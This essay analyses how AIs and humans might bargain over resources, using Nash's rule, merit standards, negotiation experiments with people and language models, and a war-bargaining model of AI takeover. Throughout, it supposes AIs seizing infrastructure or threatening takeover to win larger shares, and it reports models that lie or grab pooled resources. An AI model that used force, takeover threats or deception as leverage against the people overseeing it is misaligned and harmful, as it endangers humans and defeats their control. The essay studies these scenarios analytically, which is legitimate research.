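The bargaining rules so far take each party's fallback as given, deserved or not. Nash's formula represents the fallback as a number, whether the party is a town that spent ten years building a power station or an AI that could seize it next week. Many people would say that a fair compromise should follow merit instead, but merit could mean several things, which lead to very different divisions.

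Suppose the AI and the town run the station together, and it produces 100 units of electricity a year. If they can't agree on how to divide it, the AI will seize the station, which will produce only 60 units without the town's engineers. The town will have only its old generators, which produce 10. Each side values every unit equally, so Nash's rule splits the surplus of 30 evenly. The AI gets 75 units and the town gets 25.

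### What merit could mean

A party's contribution is what its work adds to the total. Suppose that, with no help and no seizures, the AI could have produced 20 units and the town 10. Cooperation adds the other 70, and since it takes both parties, each gets credit for half, so the AI gets 55 and the town gets 45. This way of sharing credit is called the Shapley value, and it comes up again when many AIs bargain at once. The calculation has the same form as Nash's, but it starts from what each party could produce alone instead of what each could get if talks failed. The AI gets less than under Nash's because 40 of its 60 fallback units come from the seizure.

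Desert usually refers to effort, hardship or good conduct. If the townspeople did four fifths of the hard and dangerous work, a rule that rewards hardship gives them 80 units. It is unclear how to apply this rule to an AI, since nobody knows whether AIs undergo hardship.

The AI has no reason of its own to accept an outside judge who divides the electricity according to whose aims are better. If the AI wants to use it to count grains of sand and the town wants to heat a hospital, that judge may well give the town everything, but the AI would still prefer counting sand.

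Equal standing is a rival to merit because it gives a party its share just for being a party, whatever that party has done or wants. The split depends on what we count. If we count the two sides, each gets 50 units. If we count individuals, a single AI gets almost nothing against a town of 10,000, but an AI running as a million copies gets about 99 units if each copy counts.

| Standard | AI | Town |
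|---|---|---|
| Bargaining (Nash's rule) | 75 | 25 |
| Contribution | 55 | 45 |
| Desert, measured by hardship | 20 | 80 |
| Better aims | 0 | 100 |
| Equal standing, by party | 50 | 50 |
| Equal standing, by head, one AI | 0.01 | 99.99 |
| Equal standing, by head, a million copies | 99 | 1 |

(These are shares, not weights. The frontier here is a straight line, so equal weights are compatible with every row.)

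Contribution is hard to apply as a standard between an AI and the people whose writing trained it, even though it looks like the most objective of these standards. Suppose the AI discovers an antibiotic. The discovery required both the AI and the writing, so each side can claim that it contributed everything. If they split the credit equally, the shares depend on how we group the contributors. The AI gets half if we count only it and the writers, but a quarter if we also count the chip makers and the engineers, who were indispensable too. Removing any one writer from the training data would leave the AI just as good, so by the same test each writer contributed nothing, although together they were essential. And if the AI produced some of its own training data, it has a claim on part of the writers' credit.

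People mostly ignore this problem among themselves. By convention, for example, nobody owes their old schoolteachers a percentage of their salary. But an AI and its makers would have to negotiate their own convention.

### The trumpeter's advantage

The classic objection to dividing things by power comes from a story about two musicians. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite imagined Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who live in adjoining flats separated by a thin wall. Both are free only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone and, failing that, to hear the other play alone. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew would rather they both play than have silence. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's.

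Nash's rule gives Luke a smaller share. The utilities usually used for the case give Luke 7 for playing alone, 4 for listening, 2 for silence and 1 for both playing, and give Matthew 10, 3, 1 and 2 for the same outcomes. Let p be the fraction of evenings that go to Luke. If failed talks mean that both play, the product of the gains is (3 + 3p)(8 − 7p), which is largest at p = 1/14, so Luke gets one evening in 14. If failed talks mean silence, the product is (2 + 3p)(9 − 7p), and Luke gets nearly one evening in three, although each man's musical skill and conduct as a neighbour are the same in both cases.

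John Rawls discussed the case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He held that a principle of justice must rest on features of people that are independent of their power to intimidate. Matthew gets extra evenings because he minds the noise less, and it is hard to see why that should entitle him to them.

Someone who thinks power will set the weights can agree with all of this, because they are predicting what the parties will sign, while Rawls was describing what would be just. In the power station example, the AI can get 60 units by force. Only Nash's rule and the row that counts a million copies offer it more. It would refuse the terms in every other row, unless someone could stop it from seizing the station or it already cared about the standard in question. Rawls could assume both conditions because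 he was writing about a society with courts and police, whose members have a sense of justice. If AIs and humans have no authority above them, the AI would accept those terms only if it already cared about the standard.

An AI that cares about the town's welfare can leave it with a much larger share. Suppose the AI values each unit the town receives half as much as a unit of its own. It would then accept as few as 30 units rather than use force, because force would leave the town with little and waste 30 units. Nash's rule now gives the AI 60 units and the town 40, up from 25. The town does better under the same rule because its welfare has become part of the AI's own utility function.

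### Building power into the weights

A powerful party may reject a compromise that gives both sides equal weight. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated this in *Gains from trade* with a republic that spans the galaxy and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If we put both parties' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output goes to pleasing the slug. The republic would never agree to that, and the result is not obviously fair either, since the republic represents countless individuals.

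Armstrong's remedy was to scale each party's utilities according to power. For each party, 0 is what it has without a deal, and 1 is what it would have if it controlled all of the other party's decisions. The republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so this scale magnifies the republic's utilities enormously. The slug would gain a vast amount from controlling the galaxy, so the scale shrinks the slug's utilities to almost nothing. The two parties then maximise the sum of their scaled utilities, so the slug's preferences have almost no effect on the outcome.

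Wei Dai found cases in which this goes badly wrong. Suppose Alice has 51 units of a resource, Carol has 49, and both value every unit equally. Control of Carol's resources is worth 49 to Alice, and control of Alice's is worth 51 to Carol, so each unit adds 1/49 to the weighted sum if Alice gets it and 1/51 if Carol does. The sum is therefore largest when Alice gets everything. If Carol had started with slightly more than Alice, Carol would have received everything. In another of Dai's cases, Alice and Bob start with one unit each, but Bob soon has little use for more. That lowers what control of Alice's unit is worth to him, which raises his weight, and he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units.

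Armstrong replied that any method that maximises a sum will almost always pick an end of a straight frontier. He also defended deals that leave one party worse off, arguing that agents who don't know whom they will meet should gain more from the favourable deals than they lose from the others. Dai answered that Alice may know something about whom she will meet. If she is equally likely to meet Carol, who is slightly richer, or Dave, who has almost nothing, she has an even chance of losing all she owns or gaining very little. Dai concluded that guaranteeing that nobody loses generally requires choosing the deal first and deriving the weights from it.

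Armstrong meant his scheme to respect power, but it gives everything to one of two nearly equal parties. Nash's rule would leave Alice and Carol where they started, since neither has anything to offer the other.

### How far people use a strong position

Experimenters have studied whether real negotiators follow power for decades by giving people money to divide, and some advantages turn out to count for little. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside-option principle, which holds that a party's alternative elsewhere matters only if the party would really leave for it. The experiment compared this principle with the common practice of treating the alternative as the party's disagreement payoff. The principle did well, so people don't simply reward whoever has the better alternative.

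Even fallbacks that should matter in theory affect bargaining outcomes less than predicted. In Anbarci and Feltovich's (2013) *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, pairs of people divided a sum of money while their fallbacks changed at random from round to round, between 5% and 45% of the sum. Both players knew both fallbacks. Nearly every theory predicts that each extra pound of fallback should bring its owner 50 pence more and the other player 50 pence less. The actual effect was about 20 pence when the players had to name their demands simultaneously, and about 30 pence when they could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

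If one player has a fallback of 45% and the other has 5%, theory predicts a split of 70 to 30. On these estimates, the split would be about 58 to 42 with simultaneous demands and 62 to 38 with free bargaining. The stronger player still gets more, but by a much smaller margin than theory predicts.

Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models predict a larger response than this even when they allow for risk aversion, so fear of ending up with nothing does not explain the shortfall. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs fits the main results. The shortfall persisted in late rounds and when the experimenters moderately changed the stakes. Its size varies a lot between experiments. In a 1993 alternating-offers experiment by Kahn and Murnighan, people's responses to changes in bargaining power were between 48% and 88% of the predicted size, depending on the measure.

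One reason for the shortfall is that people are drawn to an even split. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 people at the University of Aberdeen spent five minutes at a time turning strings of letters into numbers. Each correct string added 15 pence to the worker's fallback, and the experimenters quietly gave one member of each pair shorter strings. Each pair then bargained over £10. Because of the shorter strings, one player's fallback was above £5 in about a quarter of cases, so an even split would have given that player less than the fallback.

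Players responded least to bargaining power when they made demands simultaneously and an even split gave each of them at least their fallback. They responded more when they could bargain freely, and more still when one player's fallback exceeded half the money. They used their position about as fully as theory predicts only when both of these conditions held.

This is evidence against the hope that a norm of even splits would protect humans from much stronger AIs. Stronger players followed the norm when it meant giving up only a potential gain, but followed it less when it meant an actual loss. An AI that could take most of the resources by force would also face an actual loss from an even split.

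### What people do with earned claims

Older experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer seem to point the other way. Anbarci and Feltovich recount that in 1982 the two had people bargain in pairs, with one player in each pair holding a fallback of roughly 80% of the money. Many pairs still split the money evenly, so the favoured player gave up a large sum. But the players bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the deal together, and it is much easier to demand 90% from a stranger on a computer network.

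In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer tested whether people use an advantage more readily if they have earned it. Some players got the favoured position by chance, and others won it in a game of skill. Winning alone made only a small difference. Favoured players exploited their position when they had won it and the instructions also made clear that this was acceptable, and the instructions mattered more than the win. Even then, their average payoff was below their fallback. Merit and the experimenters' approval together made people more willing to use their power, so in this experiment merit supported the use of power rather than competing with it.

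An earned claim can also matter when it gives its owner no power. For example, a company might have promised two partners £70,000 and £40,000 but now have only £80,000, too little to keep both promises. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied bargaining of this kind and found that the claims strongly affected opening offers, concessions, the length of talks and whether the parties agreed. In the version published in 2005, they call such a claim a "moral property right" and argue that it has influence independent of legal rights.

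This is the best evidence here that merit has its own effect on negotiations. However, a claim that one side thinks it has earned can also help cause talks to fail.

### Language models with unequal positions

In most negotiation experiments, language models bargain for payoffs that the prompt assigns, so the experiments test how models act as delegates. The results don't fully support either view.

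A negotiator's ability is a kind of power that the disagreement point leaves out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People with the weaker agent didn't notice that they did worse, and the fairness ratings for the two models' deals were almost identical, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and after accounting for this,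 the instruction had no significant effect on prices.

Against people, the advantage depends on what is being negotiated. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiate with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus when negotiating the price of a property. The students then had extra coaching for a job negotiation with several issues to trade off, in which GPT-5 took 46.2%, not significantly different from half.

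In contests between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get larger shares, and those with better reputations tended to get smaller shares. Both effects were modest, at just under two percentage points for a typical difference between models, but we would expect neither if negotiators rewarded good conduct.

Unequal alternatives had surprisingly little effect on some small models. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than a desperate one. With full information about the house, three of the four models settled at the same median price in both cases. The fourth, o4-mini, reversed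 the expected order, paying the strong seller $226,300 and the desperate one $235,000. People who bargained over the same house, without these differences in power, reliably settled near the midpoint.

GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 however strong or weak the two sides were, but it behaved very differently when it could simply take what it wanted. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) put the same model into a game in which four agents draw on a common pool. With equal power, all six models tested shared almost perfectly equally. In a version with one dominant agent, GPT-4o-mini in that role took 95.5% of what remained in the pool, and Llama-3.3-70B took 87.4%. So a model that ignores leverage when negotiating a price may still use power when no one has to consent. Not every model does, since OpenAI's o3 took only 20.5% in the dominant role.

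*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured several influences at once in 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The patience parameters in the prompt, which told each agent how quickly the deal would lose value, accounted for 90% of the differences that the experimental design produced in how the deal was split. Patience is also decisive in Rubinstein's theory, where it reflects how much a party actually loses by waiting. In this experiment, however, an agent's owner could change it just by rewriting a sentence in the prompt, and the best setting varied with the model and its role.

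Capability affected the total surplus more than how it was divided. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Within OpenAI's family, replacing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the buyer lowered the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across companies. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's highly capable flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping 27% of the surplus. Its training had apparently left it with a habit of conceding to buyers, which neither its merit nor its fallback explains.

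Models also tend toward fairness. In the resource negotiations of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds they missed a better outcome, because their projects needed different things and neither had asked what the other needed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a 2026 review of fifteen studies, found models consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people. One of those studies looked at take-it-or-leave-it offers, where game theory predicts that the proposer keeps nearly everything. It found that the better an agent could reason, the closer it came to that prediction and the further from what people do.

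The fairness may also depend on how much the agents must give up for it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) varied how differently two agents valued what they were competing for. When the gap was small, they behaved symmetrically, and one of them passed up its most profitable response. When the gap was large, they switched abruptly to self-interested play. This resembles the Aberdeen result, in which people used their power fully once an even split required them to give up too much.

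### When both sides want to be fair

Even if AIs end up caring about fairness, they might still fail to agree, because they might care about different versions of it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) calls this normative disagreement.

Suppose two agents get nothing unless they both choose project B or both choose project S. B gives 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, while S gives 2 to each. An agent that maximises the total will choose B, and one that puts the worse-off party first will choose S. One that follows Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the expected payoffs, will want to toss a coin between them. An impartial person could defend any of these choices, but if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both will get nothing.

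Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents and then matched agents from separate training runs. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In games with several defensible outcomes, they did slightly worse if they followed the same fairness rule and much worse if they followed different ones. In a game where agents move around a grid collecting coins, one agent treated its partner's attempts at fairness as cheating and punished them.

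The same failure could happen at the power station. Suppose the AI has sincerely renounced force and asks for the 55 units it contributed, while the town asks for 80 because its people did the hard work. The claims total 135 units, but there are only 100 to divide. If neither gives way, they go back to producing 20 and 10 units separately, and together they lose 70 units because they disagree about what is just.

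Agents coordinated more reliably when the researchers gave each one a list of acceptable fairness rules and had it switch rules when it recognised that the other agent was following a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts two rules and its partner accepts only one of them, they will use the partner's rule every time. Stubbornness about fairness is therefore a form of bargaining power, and a party has a reason to adopt whichever standard of merit benefits it most and then refuse to discuss it.

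### From ten pounds to a permanent goal

The experiments contradict the claim that power alone determines what negotiators get. People with a better fallback do get more, but their advantage is often only about half what theory predicts, and a claim that someone has no power to enforce can still change a deal. There are several reasons not to expect the same restraint from AIs that are settling a compromise goal.

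The first is scale. Players in Aberdeen were dividing £10. Moderate changes in stakes made little difference, so the result probably holds for £20, but this is very weak evidence about a goal that will govern every later decision. Someone who gives up £2 to avoid looking greedy may not give up a tenth of everything they will ever have.

The even split also works because both sides recognise it as a natural stopping point. Language models have picked up some of this from human writing, but they resemble people only loosely. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models do not divide resources the way people prefer, and that they fail to use money to even out an unequal division. The models do not share a single culture either, since those from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba divided a surplus quite differently under the same instructions. Normative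 disagreement is most likely between agents that different developers trained separately.

Finally, a model that bargains over a house has no stake in it, so its generosity comes only at the expense of the person it represents. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did no better work when it would bring about outcomes they had ranked highly, so we have little evidence about how hard an AI would bargain for a goal of its own. Better reasoning brings models closer to theory, which suggests that restraint will fade as they improve if it comes from habit or confusion. But restraint that comes from caring about the other side, which was worth 15 units to the town in the power station example, need not fade, because a more capable agent can also pursue that concern more effectively.

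## How much would humans get if they had little leverage?

An AI that neither cares about people nor follows any norm of fairness would offer them only what their bargaining position forced it to offer. We can estimate how much that is with a model from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs that are about as powerful as humans, have goals that clash with ours and act rationally.

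### The bargaining model of war

Suppose the contested resources add up to 1 and humans would win a war with probability p. The winner takes everything that is left, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of the total. Humans can therefore expect p(1 − d) from a war, and the AI can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). In Goldstein's example, a side with an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources can expect 0.4.

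The two expectations add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d to divide. Humans gain from any share above p(1 − d). The AI gains if it keeps more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which means giving humans less than p(1 − d) + d. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which must be a slip, since that is what the AI expects from fighting.) The range of possible deals has width d whatever the value of p, so however weak humans become, some division is better than war for both sides, provided that war destroys something.

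If both sides value every unit of resources equally, Nash's rule splits the surplus from avoiding war in half. Humans then get p(1 − d) + d/2 of the resources, where p is their chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of resources the war would destroy. If humans have a 1% chance of winning, they get 10.8% when war would destroy 20% of the resources and about 1.05% when it would destroy only 0.1%.

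Most of that 10.8% comes from the destruction a war would cause, not from the chance of a human victory. We can rewrite the formula as p + d(½ − p), so each extra point of destruction adds nearly half a point to the share of a very weak party, whichever side does the damage. The AI expects to own almost everything after the war, so it bears almost all of the loss and will give up part of its share to avoid that loss.

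Humans own nearly everything today, but present ownership has no special standing in the model. Goldstein's version compares what each side holds now with what it could expect from fighting. If an AI held 1% of the resources and a war would destroy 20% of them, the AI would do better by fighting than by leaving things alone if its chance of winning were above 1.25%. A deal could still prevent the war, but it would have to give the AI more than it already had.

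### Who gets the surplus

The equal split is an assumption, and a very weak party depends on it heavily. Here is what humans would get under four ways of dividing the surplus, if their chance of winning is 1%:

| Destroyed by war | AI makes one final offer | Surplus split by strength | Surplus split equally | War as an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 1% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
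| 0.1% | 0.999% | 1% | 1.05% | 1.10% |

An AI that can make a single, credible final offer will offer humans barely more than they expect to get from war. The last column applies the outside-option principle, which fits cases where war starts only if one side declares it. Under this principle, the AI gets exactly what it would get from war, and humans get the whole surplus.

The column for a split by strength never changes because under that rule, which Esteban and Sákovics favour, humans get p(1 − d) + p·d = p. The damage a war would do therefore doesn't increase their share. The rule suits disputes that the parties can settle piece by piece, but a war for everything can't be settled that way, so the equal split is the more reasonable guess here. It is still only a guess, and with 20% destruction the choice of rule changes the human share by a factor of 26.

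The formula also counts only resources, but people who lose a war may be killed. Suppose humans consider being killed as bad as ending up with nothing and then losing a further tenth of the total. Under Nash's rule, their share in the first row then falls from 10.8% to just under 6% because, as in the earlier examples, the side with more to fear from failure accepts worse terms.

### Would there be a settlement at all?

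The AI researcher Matthew Barnett draws an optimistic conclusion from models of this kind. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung had argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett replied in an online discussion that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational parties who are well informed and can talk to each other, even if they don't share values. Economists often model people as caring nothing for strangers, and model firms and countries the same way, yet these models rarely predict that war is the norm. Barnett added that the models' assumptions hold however unequal the two sides are.

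Wei Dai answered that economists have no agreed explanation of why wars happen, and that many departures from the simplest model predict war. For example, an AI might put its chance of winning at 99% while humans put their own at 50%. Each side would then refuse any deal worth less than it expected from fighting. In the model above, the AI would demand at least 99% of what a war would leave, and humans would demand at least 50% of it. Both demands could be met only if a war would destroy at least about a third of everything.

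Goldstein considers an even harder case, in which leaders doubt, as many people do, that AIs could ever be real agents. These leaders would in effect put the human chance of victory at 100%, so a deal would be possible only if war destroyed about half of the resources.

Barnett granted that human irrationality could cause a war with AIs, and called such a war plausible but not the default. Humans are irrational with one another too, yet most are at peace at any given time, and Barnett saw no reason why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make war more likely. Dai replied that people have plenty of evidence about wars between humans and none about wars with AIs, so their estimates could be wildly wrong.

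Dai has the better of this particular point, though an AI could narrow the gap by demonstrating what it can do. The difficulty is that a convincing demonstration might do serious harm, or reveal methods that the AI would rather keep secret. Barnett's broader claim survives: conflicting goals are not enough to cause a war, and an AI that wants none of the things we want may still prefer a deal. (Dai also doubted that a deal would last once the AI grew stronger, which is a problem about how leverage changes over time.)

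### What a settlement would have to cover

Even if Barnett is right about peace, humans could still do badly out of it. An AI will give humans no more than it would lose by eliminating them, including the effort of the attack and whatever humans could destroy during it. That limit doesn't depend on what humans need, so what they get may not meet their needs.

Bangladesh is the most crowded of the world's large countries, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre. If everyone alive today lived at that density, humanity would occupy about 6.3 million square kilometres, or roughly 5% of the land that isn't under polar ice. This underestimates the land people need, because farming alone now takes up about a third of all land, and reducing that share would take many years. People also use nearly all the raw materials that the economy currently produces, and an AI trying to build power plants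 and factories quickly would want the same materials.

If humans have a 1% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, the equal split gives humans 10.8%. That is more than the 5% above, so there is room for everybody, although in much more cramped conditions than now. If war would destroy only 0.1%, the most the AI could rationally concede is 1.1%, which is enough for less than a quarter of the world's population. Both sides would prefer that deal to a war, even though most people would have nowhere to live. The model treats humanity as one party, so it doesn't predict who would be included.

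Trade wouldn't necessarily make up for humans' lack of leverage. Even if AIs are better than humans at everything, they can benefit from leaving humans the tasks at which humans are least far behind. Economists call this comparative advantage. It implies that people could find some work, but not that their wages would buy enough food. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* warns that comparative advantage alone won't guarantee that humans flourish.

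An AI that plans to expand into space has a further reason to be stingy at the start, because whatever it spends on people slows its growth. How much this matters depends on its patience. Suppose the AI's resources double every year, and it sets aside 5% of its initial stock as a fixed reserve for humans. It will then always be 27 days behind where it would have been. An AI with no rivals and a plan that covers billions of years may accept that delay to avoid even a slight risk of defeat, but the same delay could decide a race against another AI.

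This suggests that humans should ask for a fixed area of land rather than a percentage of everything the AI will ever own. A fixed reserve would delay a growing AI only briefly, while a permanent 5% share would apply to all of the universe it hopes to settle.

### A deal for a thousandth of the universe

Barnett has suggested that people might be well off even with a very small share of the total. *Agenda*, a 2026 proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, gives examples of possible deals. In the most extreme one, an AI believes it has a 99.9% chance of taking over and offers not to try in return for 99.9% of the reachable universe, leaving humans with 0.1%. In a milder example, the AI has a 20% chance and proposes to take 20%, leaving humans with 80%. If the humans then reveal defences that lower its chance to 5%, its share falls too.

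These splits match the odds that a takeover succeeds or fails. If every failed takeover ends in a human victory and nothing is destroyed, the two sides would also expect 99.9% and 0.1% from a fight. The deal then creates no surplus, and an AI that doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer it.

The split changes if the remaining 0.1% is entirely the chance that a failed takeover destroys everything for both sides. Humans then have no chance of winning, so their fallback is zero, while the AI's is still 99.9%. Splitting the surplus equally gives the AI 99.95% and humans 0.05%, as in another version of the example.

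The same adjustment affects the milder case. If the AI has a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of destroying the world by accident, humans win only 70% of the time. Splitting the surplus equally then gives humans 75% and the AI 25%, instead of 80% and 20%. The AI gets a better deal when it is more likely to cause an accident, because the accidents reduce the humans' chance of winning.

*Agenda* describes its examples as deliberately simplified and somewhat absurd. In the extreme example, a fair deal leaves humans with a thousandth of the universe. *Agenda* argues that humans in that position have already failed catastrophically at alignment, and that the ability to negotiate only salvages something from the failure.

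How much a 0.05% share would give humans depends on what it is a share of. If a billion galaxies are within reach, 0.05% of them is half a million galaxies. On Earth, 0.05% of the land is an area about the size of Panama, which would hold fewer than 100 million people at Bangladesh's density. An AI might sincerely offer humans the galaxies, but until humans could live there, they would have to survive on Earth, where land is scarce and the AI wants it too.

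### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

A party's share of the resources can also differ greatly from its welfare, meaning how far it gets what it wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different moral views might shape the long-term future, describes two hypothetical groups, one with fairly ordinary ideas of a good life and one that wants as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets a future that is close to ideal by its own standards, although the second has vastly more resources.

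The bargaining model shows what this could mean for humans. Return to the case in which they have a 1% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources. Score their welfare at 0 if they get nothing and at 100% if they get everything, and let the AI value every unit equally. Nash's rule then gives these results:

| What humans want | Their share | Their weight | Their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
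| Every unit matters equally | 10.8% | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| The first 0.01% of resources is enough | 0.01% | Anything from just above 0.0001 to just below 1 | 100% |
| The first 0.01% provides 90% of welfare, and the rest rises evenly with their share | 0.01% | Anything from about 0.0001 to 0.91 | 90% |

In the second row, humans get everything they want and the AI keeps 99.99% of the resources. A weight of one part in a thousand would be more than enough for this, because the machine that carries out the compromise can raise human welfare from zero to its maximum while taking almost nothing from the AI. In the first row, a weight of 0.5 gives humans a share of only 10.8%. The weight would still be 0.5 if war destroyed almost nothing and the share fell to 1%, because the frontier there is a straight line. Someone who looked only at the weights could easily conclude that humans did worst in the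 second row, although they did best there.

The third row is probably closer to how people are. They care most about food, safety, health and the people they love, and would also like more of everything else. Nash's rule gives them the first 0.01% and no more. By then they have gained so much from the deal that more resources would add little to the product of the two sides' gains, while each unit would still reduce the AI's gain by as much as before.

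The result also depends on when the bargaining happens. Suppose humans already had their first 0.01% of the resources and would keep it even if they lost a war. Only the last tenth of their welfare would then be at stake, and the same rule would again give them 10.8% of the resources. Their share would be about a thousand times larger, but their welfare would rise only from 90% to 91%. Forethought makes a similar point about bargaining among people. If people bargained now, many could get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they were very rich, those wants would already be met, and what they still wanted would grow in proportion to their wealth.

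It is less clear that human wants are so modest. Most self-interested wants seem to be, since a second house adds less to a person's life than the first. But Forethought points out that someone could coherently have a selfish want that is never satisfied. They might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Others may want more than a rival has, such as a larger galaxy-scale work of art. If the rival is an AI with 99.95% of the universe, a small share cannot satisfy them.

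The behaviour of the very rich is weak evidence that people still have selfish wants even at great wealth. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give away about $50 billion. If their selfish wants had run out, we might expect them to give away much more, though they may just be slow to give or prefer to keep their companies.

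Some unselfish wants also can't be met with a small share of resources. A person who wants as many happy people as possible to exist would regard the 0.05% deal as a loss of 99.95% of what the universe could have been worth. A better-designed compromise would not help much unless the same resources could serve both the AI's projects and the happy people. Forethought thinks this is unlikely when each side's goal keeps growing with resources and requires a very particular use of them.

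So the claim that humans would be fine with a tiny share holds only for some human goals. It is strongest for people who want long, comfortable lives and who survive the period when everything is still on Earth, and weakest for people whose aims are as large as the AI's.

### When there is no leverage at all

So far, we have assumed that the losses from war don't depend on the odds, but in practice the winner of a very unequal fight tends to lose little. Goldstein says that bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power approaches its limit. Goldstein's analysis therefore covers only AIs in a wide middle range of power.

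In the model, the most that humans can get is p(1 − d) + d, which approaches zero as p and d do. At p = 0, an equal split of the resources that war would destroy gives humans d/2. If an AI were certain to win a war that would destroy only a millionth of the resources, humans would get half a millionth.

Barnett's claim that the models hold at any level of inequality is correct for the model as written, in which some deal is always better for both sides than war. But the model assumes that keeping the peace takes no resources. Dai pointed out that the parties also need a way to keep the peace that both believe will work, and that it must not use more resources than they save by avoiding war. Suppose writing the agreement, monitoring it and settling disputes takes 0.2% of all resources. If a war would destroy 20%, both sides can still gain from a deal. If a war would destroy 0.1%, no division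 can make both sides better off than fighting, and the AI has no reason to negotiate. An agreement therefore becomes impossible before human leverage reaches zero.

Humans without leverage could still get something if it didn't set back the AI's goals. For example, an AI might be able to build its data centres in either of two places, and building in one of them would flood a city. If the AI has no preference between them, sparing the city is the only efficient outcome. But an AI that doesn't need the humans' agreement has no reason to find out which outcome they prefer.

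If humans have no leverage, what they get depends on whether the AI cares about them and how much of its resources they need. Suppose an AI would give up at most 0.1% of everything it could ever have to see people fully satisfied. If satisfying them takes 0.01%, the AI will do so without any bargaining, because it values the result ten times as much as the resources it gives up. If the AI's ambitions are confined to Earth and people need 5% of the land, it would have to give up fifty times as much as it is willing to. If people's welfare rises evenly with land up to that 5%, the AI values even the first square kilometre more than the welfare it would bring, so it gives them nothing.

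## Where would human leverage come from, and would it last?

Humans still have plenty of leverage. They do most of the world's work, own the data centres and power stations, and can switch AI systems off. An AI that attacked humans might lose, and other AIs might side with the humans. These advantages have different weak points, but progress in AI threatens all of them.

### Labour

Irreplaceable workers can bargain by threatening to stop working. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to them once computers could do every job. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay fixed. In the model, as computing power expands, machines take on all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside them. Some supplementary work may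 stay entirely human, but only because wages there are too low to justify using computing power for it.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model. A worker saves the computing power a machine would use for the same job, and is paid at most what that computing power is worth. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages are at least as high as before AI, since people could always set up a zone without AI and work as they did before. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce inputs, such as land and energy, although AI might also expand their supply.

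Workers can earn a decent wage without having leverage, however. Suppose today's economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. If all the workers stopped, output would fall to almost nothing and the owners would lose their 40. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the later economy, where total output is what the computers produce plus what people produce. Say the computers produce 1,000 units and people add 60, which they receive as wages. If everyone stops work, output and the wage bill both fall by 60, and the owners of the computers still have their 1,000.

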